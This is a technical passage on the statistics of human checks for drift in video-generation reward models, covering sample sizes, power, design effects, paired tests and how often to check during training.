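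Even with an agreement rate of 63%, this reward model predicts a rater's choice better than another rater does, because two raters agreed with each other only 59.4% of the time. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) turns this comparison into a measure called rater equivalence, the smallest number of raters whose combined judgment predicts another rater's choice as well as the model does. Under the formula, the majority of three raters would match a fourth about 63% of the time, so the reward model in this example has a rater equivalence of about three.

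The chance that a rater picks the consensus choice, q, can also change during training. If clips become more alike and q falls from 0.80 to 0.72, observed agreement drops from 74% to 68% even if the reward model still picks the consensus choice 90% of the time. The developer can't identify the cause from one vote per pair. Collecting several votes on some pairs in each round would show whether the raters also agree less with one another. If they do, the likely cause is closer pairs or less careful raters rather than a worse reward model.

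### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that raters and the reward model make mistakes independently. Resnick and colleagues show why this assumption matters. If human labels are right 90% of the time, a perfect classifier would match 90% of them. A classifier that is right only 80% of the time could also match 90%, if it repeated every human error and made its other errors where the labels were right. They consider it generally unsafe to assume independence, since people and automated classifiers may rely on different features.

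Suppose a reward model picks the consensus choice 80% of the time and a rater picks it 72% of the time (q = 0.72). If their errors are independent, they will agree on 63% of pairs. Agreement would be 92% if the reward model erred only where the rater did, and 52% if they never erred on the same pair. Training a generator on the reward could move the agreement rate within this range. If the generator learns to make sharp, nearly still clips that earn high reward, hurried raters may also prefer them, and the agreement rate would then rise as the reward model got worse.

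Uneven difficulty breaks the assumption in another way, because raters and the reward model both tend to make mistakes on close pairs. It also lowers the ceiling on how often the model can agree with single votes. If 19% of pairs were obvious to everyone and raters chose at random on the rest, raters would still show the same 59.4% agreement, but even the best possible reward model would agree with single votes only 59.4% of the time. The 72% ceiling is therefore the most favourable case. Three votes per pair cannot show where the true ceiling lies between 59% and 72%, but four or more votes on some pairs can help.

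Developers can test for shared errors on pairs with a known answer. If raters miss 10% of these pairs and the reward model misses 20%, both should miss the same pair 2% of the time if their errors are independent. If the overlap is much higher, the formula overestimates the reward model's accuracy. The result applies only to the defects in those pairs, so the formula is safer for planning a check than for converting an observed rate into a "true" one.

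### Three votes per pair or three times as many pairs

A team with a budget of 600 votes per round could collect three votes on each of 200 pairs or one vote on each of 600. Suppose the reward model's match with the consensus falls from 90% to 80% between two rounds, with q at 0.72. The last column shows the observed fall divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error. A higher value means the fall is easier to distinguish from sampling error.

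| How the team uses 600 votes per round | Observed fall | Fall divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One vote on each of 600 pairs | 67% to 63% | 1.58 |
| Three votes on each of 200 pairs, all counted | 67% to 63% | 1.44 |
| Three votes on each of 200 pairs, majority only | 74% to 68% | 1.35 |

Majority voting makes the fall larger, but having fewer pairs more than cancels the gain. A second vote on the same pair reduces noise from raters, while a vote on a new pair also reduces noise from the choice of pairs.

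Experiments on other tasks mostly favor spreading a fixed number of ratings across more items. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, simulated repeated studies from nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages. With the number of ratings fixed, they got more stable rankings of translation systems from one rating per item than from two ratings per item on half as many documents. They warn that other tasks may have different kinds of noise. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports that spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 settings tested, and that the difference was significant in 14.

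Whether it is better to add items or raters per item depends on what one measures. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) explains that more items generally help when the goal is to match the majority vote, and more raters per item help when the goal is to capture the range of opinion. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) seems to favour more raters. In its simulations, based on labels for comments, chatbot conversations and job-related tweets, the smallest total number of ratings that sufficed almost always involved more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that counting wins favours more items, at least in simulated data. An agreement rate is also a count, of matches, so a check that uses one benefits more from extra pairs than from extra raters per pair.

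Resnick and colleagues give another reason to score a reward model against individual votes, even when each pair has several. A majority vote gives the same result whether people split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. They recommend scoring against each rater separately and averaging the results when no objective answer exists, or when a mistake on a clear case is worse than one on a borderline case. This applies to preferences between two videos.

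Several votes per pair are better in other circumstances:

- **Pairs are expensive.** If producing and scoring a pair costs as much as a vote, two or three votes per pair give the most precise agreement rate for the money in the example above. Single votes are best while a pair costs less than about 30% of a vote.
- **The supply of pairs is fixed.** Anchor pairs are the main case, since more votes are the only way to learn more from them.
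- **The team needs a verdict on a particular pair,** for instance to use it as a training label or to decide which clips to inspect.
- **The team needs to know q,** which single votes cannot show.

With 600 votes, a sensible compromise is to collect one vote on each of 450 pairs and three on each of 50 others, chosen at random. Fifty pairs are only enough to estimate q to within about 0.1, so the team should pool the three-vote pairs from several rounds if q seems stable.

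The number of raters matters as well as the number of votes. A rater who likes lively clips brings that taste to every pair, so 600 votes from three people are less informative than 600 votes from sixty. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using social media comments that people had labelled in batches of 20. When their simulation accounted for the same people judging a whole batch, the number of labels needed to tell two models apart rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures and doubled on three others. Riley and colleagues recommend giving every rater an equal share of the work, so that no one person's habits dominate.

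### Careless votes and different tastes

A q of 0.72 can arise in different ways. Everyone might prefer the same video but answer at random 57% of the time. Or everyone might answer carefully, with 72% of viewers preferring livelier clips and 28% preferring steadier ones. Raw agreement is 59.4% in both cases. More careful raters would remove the disagreement in the first case but not in the second, where a generator that satisfied the majority would displease more than a quarter of its viewers.

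Cycles help to separate the two. A rater's choices form a cycle if the rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If each choice independently matched a common ranking with probability q, cycles would appear with probability q(1 − q), or about 20% of the time when q is 0.72. In Li and colleagues' study, they appeared in 5 of the 240 combinations of prompt and pass, or 2.1%. The three clips for a prompt almost always had a consistent order within each pass, but that order differed between passes.

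This rules out random answers to individual comparisons as the main cause of disagreement, but it doesn't prove that tastes differed. A rater who glanced at one clip, formed a mistaken impression and remembered it would also give consistent answers. A more direct test is to show raters some pairs again with the sides swapped, after enough time that they no longer remember their first answers. Careless raters would contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, while raters with settled tastes would repeat their choices.

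### What filtering gains and hides

Most annotation projects try to raise agreement, often by correcting the raters. For VideoScore, He and colleagues found several raters too lenient and corrected them to match the team's understanding of the scale. Higher agreement after such a correction partly reflects how well raters have learned the team's standard. Wu and colleagues instead sent WorldReasonBench videos with widely differing ratings to extra annotators, so that each had at least four ratings. This adds information about contested videos, although their reported alpha of 0.744 is for the ratings after this step.

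Lian and colleagues changed how videos are labeled instead of filtering the raters. Their annotators pass or fail each video, and the team treats every passing video as better than every failing one, even across prompts. This avoids asking people to choose between two clips of similar quality, and it produced more consistent labels. It also discards differences within each group, and the team acknowledges that a "pass" may hide real gradations on some qualities. If all of a checkpoint's clips pass, later checkpoints can produce steadily worse clips without changing the check's results until some clips fail.

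In *Aligning Human Sense*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) filtered their labels with a method they call elite-guided filtering. Four annotators rated each video, and the ratings counted as reliable if at least three were identical and the fourth differed by no more than one point. Ratings of 3, 3, 3 and 4 pass this test, but 3, 3, 4 and 4 do not. Ratings of how well the video matched the described action failed for 28.8% of videos, and ratings of motion failed for 42.9%. The team trained a scoring model on the reliable videos, used it to replace the ratings of the others, and dropped low-scoring outliers.

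The reward model trained on the result was slightly more accurate. With ties included, its accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.6% on action and from 65.7% to 71.7% on motion. On a test set of about 100 pairs, that is about two more correct pairs on action and six more on motion. Zhai and colleagues regard the disagreement as noise that is unsuitable for training. Some of it surely is, but the rule treats careless ratings and real divisions of opinion the same way. In place of the disputed ratings, the scoring model supplies the kind of judgment people make when they agree.

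Dropping contested pairs, where raters disagree, may be acceptable for training data, but in a check it can remove the evidence the check is meant to collect. Suppose a reward model agrees with raters on 90% of clear pairs and 55% of contested ones. If 40% of pairs are contested, overall agreement is 76%. If training makes the clips harder to judge and the contested share rises to 60%, overall agreement falls to 69%, but a team that drops contested pairs would report 90% both times.

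Teams should exclude raters for failing control pairs or contradicting themselves on repeated pairs, but never for disagreeing with the majority. They should also report the agreement rate with and without the excluded votes. If a minority of careful raters keeps preferring the older checkpoint, the team should look at the clips those raters chose.

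## How many judgments it takes to detect drift

If 55 of 100 voters prefer the new checkpoint's videos, the new checkpoint may be better, or the result may be due to chance and another hundred voters might have favoured the old one. Collecting more votes makes such chance results less likely. The number of votes a team needs depends on how small a change it wants to detect and how often it can accept a wrong answer.

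### Significance and power

A check can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. A significance test limits false alarms. The team assumes a null hypothesis, for instance that people have no overall preference, and calculates the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as lopsided as the observed one. This probability is the p-value. By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05, so about 5% of checks give a false alarm when nothing has changed.

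Statistical power is the probability that the test detects a real change of a given size. At 80% power, a common target, the team misses one such change in five. The machine translation study *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) explains that power depends on the size of the true difference, the variation in individual judgments and the number of judgments. It recommends describing an evaluation by its minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference it would reliably detect.

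### Sample size for a win rate

Suppose people cast n independent votes, all of which pick a winner. When the true win rate is near 50%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. The result is significant at the 5% level if the observed rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For 90% power, the true rate has to be another 1.28 standard errors further out, because an estimate falls more than 1.28 standard errors short of the truth only 10% of the time. The preference margin δ must therefore equal 3.24 standard errors:

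δ = 3.24 × 0.5/√n, which gives n ≈ 2.63/δ²

If the true win rate is 60%, then δ = 0.1 and n = 263. With 263 votes the standard error is 3.1 points, so any observed win rate above 56% is significant. A checkpoint with a true win rate of 60% will score above 56% nine times out of ten. For 80% power, 0.84 replaces 1.28 and the constant drops from 2.63 to 1.96.

| True win rate | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
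|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,910 | 6,570 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 87 | 117 |

Detecting a margin half as large takes four times as many votes. Zhang and colleagues surveyed papers on video generation and found that many used fewer than 100 samples per model for human evaluation. With 100 votes, a study has a 90% chance of detecting a preference only if the true win rate is at least about 66%. It would miss a true win rate of 60% about half the time.

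The formula counts only votes that pick a winner. In the *Diffusion-DRF* study, annotators chose neither video in 54% of their judgments. At that rate, a team would need about 570 judgments to get 263 decided votes.

### Margins in chat, image and code preferences

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied this formula to four existing datasets of human preferences, none of which included video. Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench contain comparisons of chat models, the first on prompts written by visitors and the second on a fixed set of prompts. Pick-a-Pic contains choices between generated images, and BigCodeArena contains choices between AI-written programs that people could run. Lee called a comparison a near tie if its margin was 0.10 or less, meaning a win rate between 40% and 60%. The last column gives the formula's result for the median margin among near ties.

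| Collection | Comparisons | Near ties | Median margin among near ties | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 | 18% | 0.072 | 510 |
| MT-Bench | 15 | 20% | 0.037 | 1,900 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 5,016 | 14% | 0.045 | 1,300 |
| BigCodeArena | 66 | 41% | 0.049 | 1,100 |

Lee gives higher vote counts for images and code, about 1,600 and 1,364, but these do not follow from the median margins reported with them. The share of near ties among the images is also rough, because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten votes. With ten votes, two equally good generators would show a margin above 0.10 about a third of the time.

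Half of the Chatbot Arena pairs had margins above 0.32, for which 26 votes are enough, although Lee's abstract presents small margins as the usual case. Lee attributes the large margins to selection, since pairs with a clear winner attract more votes. Near ties are still the relevant cases for detecting drift, because two checkpoints of one generator usually differ less than rival products do. When people compared the three video generators that Li and colleagues trained with different reward models, the margins were between 0.046 and 0.071.

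Lee recommends estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 decided votes, then using the formula to calculate the size of the full study. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate in a 50-vote pilot implies a full study of about 730 votes. If the pilot margin is below about 0.05, Lee advises the team to switch to prompts that bring out differences more clearly or to report the comparison as underpowered, meaning too small to detect the effect.

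A pilot of this size is too imprecise for that calculation. With 28 wins in 50 votes, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 42% to 70%. If the true rate were 70%, 67 votes would be enough, but if it were 50%, no number would be. A safer approach is for the team to decide in advance how large a loss would matter and plan enough votes to detect it. The team can then use the pilot to estimate how often raters declare ties and how strongly votes on the same clips agree.

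### Choosing where to spend the votes

Lee proves that concentrating votes on the kinds of prompt where the checkpoints differ most does not save votes when the signal is diffuse, meaning that all kinds of prompt are about equally informative. The evidence from a set of votes grows roughly with the sum of Nδ² over the kinds of prompt, where N is the number of votes on each kind and δ is its margin.

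Suppose a team has 400 votes to divide among four equally common kinds of image. The sum is each kind's votes times its squared margin, added across the four kinds. If the margin is 0.05 on every kind, the sum is 400 × 0.0025 = 1, however the team divides the votes. If the margin is 0.10 on pictures of people and zero on the rest, an even division gives 100 × 0.01 = 1, putting every vote on people gives 4, and putting none on them gives 0. A team that doesn't know where the difference lies risks leaving out that kind and getting 0. Lee's theorem shows that, up to constant factors, no method has a better worst case than dividing the votes in proportion to how common each kind of prompt is.

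When the signal is concentrated, a two-stage method can do better. The team first collects a few votes on every kind of prompt, then collects the rest on the kinds with the largest apparent margins. Lee tested this method by replaying existing votes. It did not raise average power on Chatbot Arena, and raised it only from 6.7% to 8.1% on MT-Bench.

Even with proportional allocation, the team should analyse each kind of image separately. Suppose the new checkpoint wins only 40% of comparisons on pictures of people, which make up a quarter of the set, and 50% on everything else. Its overall win rate is 47.5%, and a single test on all the votes needs about 4,200 votes for 90% power. Four separate tests need only about 1,430 votes in total, even if each uses a stricter significance level of 1.25% to keep the risk of any false alarm near 5%.

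The stricter level matters because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. If a team tests eight questions at the 5% level each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34% when the answers are independent. *Statistical quality of experience analysis* (Brunnström and Barkowsky, 2018) found that in tests of video quality, the usual 15 participants are unlikely to be enough after correcting for the number of comparisons, while 24 are more likely to be.

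The software library *evalci* (2026) offers one such correction, Holm's method, for comparisons of language models. With eight tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7 and so on, and the procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. A team can also avoid the correction for one question, most naturally overall preference, by naming it in advance as the one that decides the outcome.

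### Detecting a fall in agreement

A fall in the agreement rate takes more judgments to detect than a win rate that differs from 50%, because both the earlier and the later rate contain sampling error. If the true rate falls from p₁ to p₂, each check needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgments for 80% power at the 5% level, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². For 90% power, the number is a third higher.

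| Fall in the observed agreement rate | Judgments per check |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 75% to 65% | 330 |
| 75% to 70% | 1,250 |
| 67.3% to 63.0% | 1,900 |

In both the top and bottom rows, a reward model goes from picking the consensus choice on 90% of pairs to picking it on 80%. The top row assumes that raters always pick the consensus choice, while the bottom row assumes that they disagree as often as raters in the IsoVRBench study did. Disagreement between raters therefore makes the check more than nine times as large.

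The illustrative check for an image-to-video reward used 200 pairs to measure agreement, which gave about the same precision as 147 pairs chosen at random. Comparing two such checks would have 80% power only for a fall in agreement of about 15 percentage points or more, such as from 75% to 60%, so it would usually miss a gradual decline.

A large first check reduces the number of judgments needed in later ones. If the team collects 1,000 judgments before training begins, each later check needs only about 210, instead of 330, to detect a fall from 75% to 65%.

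### Reusing the same items

The formula for two agreement rates treats the checks as separate samples. When the same items appear in both, a paired test may need fewer judgments. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains why with a model that splits each score into random noise and a part that depends on the question. If the same questions are hard for both systems, subtracting one system's scores from the other's cancels that shared difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derives a sample-size formula for language-model tests from such paired comparisons.

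For results that are either a match or a mismatch, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It uses only the items whose result changed. Let b be the number of items that went from match to mismatch and c the number that went the other way. If nothing has changed overall, b and c should be about equal, and

(b − c)² / (b + c)

will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

The test works especially well for comparing two versions of a reward model against the same human votes. Suppose a team refits its reward model and scores 500 pairs with the old and new versions. The versions give different choices on 60 pairs, and the rater agrees with the old version on 40 of these and with the new one on 20. The statistic is 20²/60 = 6.7, and p is about 0.01. Overall agreement falls from 68% to 64%, and a test that treated the two rates as coming from separate samples would give p = 0.18.

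The fixed anchor pairs also suit McNemar's test, because raters judge the same clips in each round. The clips for measuring agreement change with each checkpoint, so the team can reuse only the images and prompts. Pairing by image saves judgments only if agreement is consistently lower on some images than on others.

Detecting a fall in agreement from 75% to 65% takes about 155 images, instead of 330, if 15% of images go from match to mismatch and 5% go the other way. If the two results for an image are unrelated, 42.5% of images switch between match and mismatch, and about 330 are needed again. New random seeds can turn an easy pair into a hard one, so a team should measure the correlation between the two results before it plans a smaller check. The power calculation in *evalci* includes a simulation that lets the user vary how strongly shared difficulty links two sets of results.

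### Votes on the same clips

These sample sizes assume that votes are independent. Several votes on one pair of clips are not, because if a face melts in one clip, nearly everyone will choose the other. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) measures the resulting loss of precision with the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965. With m votes per pair, it is

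1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in votes that comes from differences between pairs. Each extra vote on a pair adds as much information as the first if ρ is 0, and none if ρ is 1. Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent votes that would give the same precision.

As m grows, the effective sample size for one pair approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. This limit also affects automatic judges. In an experiment in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times, and the ten ratings had an effective sample size of only 1.07 to 1.81.

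Lee found almost no such loss in Chatbot Arena, but nearly every vote on a given pair of models there came from a different prompt, so the result does not carry over to a check with several votes per image. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) shows how the problem can be missed in planning. The researchers calculated how many pairs of results they needed, but several pairs came from each programming task. When they later made the task the unit of analysis, they had a sample of 36 tasks, a number they had not chosen with a power calculation.

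### The ICReward study again

The ICReward students had 20 raters and three images. If ρ was 0.2, the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 60 votes in a comparison were equivalent to about 12.5 independent ones. Recruiting more raters would hardly have helped, because each image could contribute at most 1/0.2 = 5 effective votes, or 15 in all.

Three images are too few to estimate ρ, so it is simpler to treat each image as one result. Raters favoured ICReward's pick over the baseline's on all three. If neither method were better, all three images would still favour the same method with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. This is the smallest p-value possible with three images, so no result from them can be significant at the 5% level. A unanimous result would need at least six images to be significant (p = 0.03).

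In the comparison between ICReward's picks and the generator trained on its scores, the images split two to one, the most even split possible with three images, so p is 1. Treating all the votes as independent could have given a much smaller p-value, but it would have tested only whether people prefer these particular clips, not whether training improves the generator's videos in general.

### The IsoVRBench win rates again

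One of the three generators in the IsoVRBench comparisons learned from VideoReward. The other two learned from Li and colleagues' own reward models, IsoVRM-Q2 and IsoVRM-VR. IsoVRM-Q2 was trained only on intervention pairs, while IsoVRM-VR started from VideoReward. Each comparison has 240 votes, three on each of 80 prompts. Fleiss' kappa estimates ρ when votes are between two options, so the reported kappas of 0.26, 0.17 and 0.11 can be used as ρ to calculate the design effects.

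| Comparison | Win rate | p if votes are independent | Design effect | Effective votes | p after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsoVRM-Q2 over VideoReward | 56.2% | 0.053 | 1.52 | 158 | 0.12 |
| IsoVRM-VR over VideoReward | 57.1% | 0.028 | 1.34 | 179 | 0.058 |
| IsoVRM-Q2 over IsoVRM-VR | 54.6% | 0.16 | 1.22 | 197 | 0.20 |

One comparison is significant if the votes are independent, and none is significant after the correction. Combining the top two rows gives stronger evidence against the VideoReward version, which lost 272 of 480 votes. Each prompt then has six votes, and if their average correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 2 and p is about 0.04. The study therefore gives moderate evidence that people like the VideoReward version least, but little evidence about which of the other two is better.

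To detect a true win rate of 57.1% with 90% power, Li and colleagues would have needed about 520 prompts with one vote each. Collecting three votes per prompt would have reduced the number of prompts to about 234 but increased the total number of votes to about 700.

### Votes from the same rater

Votes by one person are also correlated because they share that person's taste. The correlation may be small, but m is now the number of votes per rater, which can be large. If raters' personal win rates for the new checkpoint vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, ρ is about 0.0144. When three raters cast 200 votes each, the design effect is 3.9, and their 600 votes carry as much information as 155 independent votes. Spreading the 600 votes across sixty raters, ten each, lowers the design effect to 1.13 and raises the equivalent number of independent votes to about 530.

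In a simulation by Pandita and colleagues with 5,000 ratings of chatbot conversations, accounting for which rater gave each rating raised a p-value from 0.019 to 0.045.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows that a similar limit applies to benchmarks scored by language models. Adding test questions cannot remove the error that comes from how a particular judge treats a particular system, and only adding judges can. When judges rated one answer at a time, this error was large enough to limit what a single judge could establish, but it nearly vanished when they chose between two answers.

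The paired format introduced a position bias: a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. If human raters had the same bias and always saw the new checkpoint's clip first, the new checkpoint would appear to win 54.3% to 45.7% against an equally good one. Collecting more votes would only make this false difference look more certain.

### When a check finds no significant change

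Suppose the new checkpoint wins 45 of 100 votes against the old one. The difference is far from significant (p = 0.32), but the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 35% to 55%, so the result is compatible with both a small improvement and a serious decline. Lee recommends calling such a comparison underpowered instead of treating the two systems as equivalent.

Many evaluations are too small to detect the typical difference between systems. Wei and colleagues analysed 4,004 comparisons of translation systems, with about 600 human judgments per system. In nine of the ten language pairs with the most comparisons, the median difference between systems was smaller than the minimum detectable effect. For English to French, for example, the median difference was 1.2 points on a 100-point scale and the minimum detectable effect was 3.8. Anand found a similar gap for language-model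 judges, whose benchmarks had minimum detectable differences of 0.41 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale, while the median of 60 published improvements was 0.28 points.

Once the study is done, the confidence interval is more useful than a power calculation based on the observed win rate, because it shows which losses the data have not ruled out. The power calculation does not help because its result depends only on the p-value. A result with p = 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%.

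Small checks also exaggerate the changes they detect. If the true win rate is 55%, a check with 100 votes finds a significant improvement about one time in six, and only when the observed rate is around 60% or more. The observed margin over 50% is then at least twice the true margin.

### Testing that a checkpoint is not much worse

A team that wants evidence of no serious decline can run a non-inferiority test. Before collecting votes, it chooses the largest loss it would accept, for example 5 points. The null hypothesis is now that the new checkpoint's true win rate against the old one is 45% or lower, so the checkpoint passes only if the votes provide evidence against a loss that large. The test is one-sided because only a loss counts against the checkpoint. If the two checkpoints are in fact equally good, the number of votes for 80% power at the 5% level is

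n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 620

With 620 votes, the checkpoint passes if it wins at least 48.3% of them, which puts the lower end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval above 45%.

The number of votes needed depends heavily on the new checkpoint's true win rate. Showing that any loss is under 5 points takes about 315 votes if the new checkpoint is slightly better, at 52%, but about 1,700 if it is slightly worse, at 48%. For equally good checkpoints, reducing the margin from 5 points to 2 raises the requirement from 620 votes to nearly 3,900.

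Testing each checkpoint only against the one before it can miss gradual drift. Suppose each checkpoint has a true win rate of 48% against the previous one. Every step is within the 5-point margin, but under the Bradley-Terry formula, the tenth new checkpoint would win only 31% of votes against the starting generator. A team should therefore also test each checkpoint against a fixed opponent, such as the starting generator.

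The same method works for the agreement rate. If the rate stays at 75%, ruling out a 5-point fall takes about 930 judgments in each of two checks. Ruling out a true fall from 90% to 80% in how often the reward model picks the consensus choice takes about 1,450 judgments per check if raters disagree as much as those in the IsoVRBench study.

Careless voting is more dangerous in a non-inferiority test than in an ordinary one. Random votes pull the win rate towards 50%, which makes an ordinary test more likely to miss a decline and a non-inferiority test more likely to pass a bad checkpoint. If careful viewers would choose the new checkpoint only 42% of the time and half the votes are random, the expected win rate is 46%, within the 5-point margin. With enough votes, the checkpoint would almost certainly pass. Control pairs with an obvious difference are therefore especially important in this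 kind of test.

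## How often to check and what to do after an alarm

Even a large human check applies only to the checkpoint that people judged. Training continues afterwards, so a team that relies on these checks has to repeat them.

### What "periodic" should count

Checks are easiest to schedule by calendar time, but this works poorly when training is fast. The fixed reward that Su and colleagues used failed within a few hundred updates, and a full run of their method, CoRe, takes about two hours on four H100 GPUs. At that speed, a team could finish more than 80 runs between weekly checks.

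Counting training steps is better, but a step does not always change the generator by the same amount. When Su and colleagues built reward models from different layers of the generator's network, dynamic degree fell below 30% after 850 updates with the best layer and 290 with the worst. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, matters too. In one run where they refitted the reward without CoRe's other restraints, the generated videos had lost most of their motion by step 750. In another such run, with a learning rate 2.5 times higher, dynamic degree had fallen to 16.7 by step 450.

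Distance from the starting generator is the most relevant measure for scheduling checks, because a reward model becomes unreliable on videos unlike those it learned from. Gao and colleagues' curves for language models depend on the square root of the KL divergence, so checks spaced evenly on that scale would come at KL values of, for example, 1, 4, 9 and 16. This divergence is hard to compute over whole videos. *KVPO* (2026), a training method for generators that make a video piece by piece, computes it only over the group of candidates sampled for an update. Such values can be used to order the checkpoints of one run, but a threshold from one method may not apply to another.

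The reward is a poor measure of how much the generator has changed. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) reports that rewards lose their ability to tell videos apart as training proceeds, so the score can level off while the generator keeps changing. A practical rule is to run a human check after a fixed number of steps, or sooner if any automatic measure that takes little compute, such as dynamic degree or sharpness, has moved by a set amount. The software has to compute those measures often, because dynamic degree fell 54 points in 50 steps in the faster of the two runs.

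### Earlier practice in games and language models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared one- to two-second clips of the agent's current behaviour throughout training, and the team kept refitting the reward model to their choices. In a separate experiment, the team collected all the comparisons at the start, and the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless volleys. The labels in that experiment came from the game's true score, so human error can't explain the failure.

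Their labelling rate fell in inverse proportion to the number of training steps, so each doubling of training got the same number of labels. For example, steps 1,000 to 2,000 would get as many as steps 2,000 to 4,000. They wanted a good reward model from the start that they could still adapt later. Using this schedule to check a fixed reward would be risky, because the longest gaps between checks would come when the generator had changed most.

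Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) came closer to a human check in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained several language models against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare each model's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. Each measurement came from a separately trained model, so the results show how far optimization can go, but not how often to check a single run.

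In the same project, ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap, agreed with people on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained only on examples. On summaries from the model trained with human feedback, it agreed on about 50%, no better than guessing, while the learned reward models still agreed on 62%. Some of ROUGE's decline may have come from the summaries becoming more alike.

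Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to people and retraining on all the labels collected so far. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who trained an assistant at Anthropic, updated their preference models and the assistant roughly every week with new human data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes repeatedly updating the preference data, evaluation prompts and reward models as normal in production.

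### Repeated rounds in video projects

Video developers describe similar rounds but give few details of timing. In the *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025), annotators rated the generator's videos and the developers trained the generator on these preferences with DPO, but the gains levelled off. The developers suspect that the labelled videos, which came from earlier versions of the generator, had become too easy to tell apart. By then the generator rarely produced the distortions that had separated good clips from bad ones. They propose periodically fine-tuning a reward model on new human labels, but they specify no interval and report no test.

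*Seedance 1.0* reports that separate rounds of learning between the generator and reward models were more stable and easier to control than updating the reward models continuously. It doesn't give the number of rounds or the interval between them.

*Dual-IPO* (2025) instead collects a small set of human labels at the start and then lets the reward model learn from automatically generated labels, because its developers consider new human labels in every round too slow and expensive for small research groups. This avoids the delay but provides no human evidence about later checkpoints. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also lacks new human evidence, since it studies repeated cycles of labelling, refitting and optimization in language models with a larger reward model in place of people.

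### SimuScene's check at three stages

SimuScene, the project on code-drawn animations described in *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, has an actual series of human checks on one generator, its 7-billion-parameter model. An output passes if every question about the finished video gets a positive answer. People and an automatic judge assessed the outputs at three stages:

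| Stage | Passed by the judge | Passed by people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 4.4% | 6.1% | 88.2% |
| After training on the reward | 11.1% | 15.8% | 88.7% |

The 100% agreement is uninformative because a judge that rejected everything would have scored the same. The base model produced a playable video in only 0.2% of attempts, and none passed. Kappa is undefined because expected agreement is also 100%, which makes the formula 0/0.

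The 88.2% agreement rate cannot cover all the outputs. If the judge passed 4.4% of them and people passed 6.1%, the two could disagree on at most 10.5%, so they would agree on at least 89.5%. The rate may cover only playable videos, which made up 30% of outputs after supervised fine-tuning and 81.5% after training on the reward. If so, people passed about a fifth of the playable videos at both stages, so a judge that rejected everything would agree with them about 80% of the time. Kappa would be about 0.59 at both stages, with no sign that agreement fell during reward training.

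People also confirmed the improvement, since the pass rate in human ratings rose by more than the pass rate from the judge. But the judge was not one of the three vision-language models that supplied the reward, so the results do not show how often the reward matched human judgment. The reward was also not a learned score for video consistency.

Only the last of the three stages came after training on the reward. That training took 150 steps, or about 24 hours at the reported average of 579 seconds per step, which is less than the roughly 30 hours of human judging per model.

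### False alarms when checks repeat

If nothing changes and a team runs ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each uses 0.5%. A result must then be 2.81 standard errors from the expected value instead of 1.96, and for 80% power the sample grows by a factor of

(2.81 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 1.7

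Detecting a true win rate of 60% takes about 333 votes per check instead of 196, and detecting a fall in agreement from 75% to 65% takes about 550 judgments instead of 330.

Checks that share a baseline are correlated. If a team compares ten later agreement rates with a single first check of the same size, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 29%. False alarms tend to occur together, because a first rate that is too high by chance makes every later rate look like a decline.

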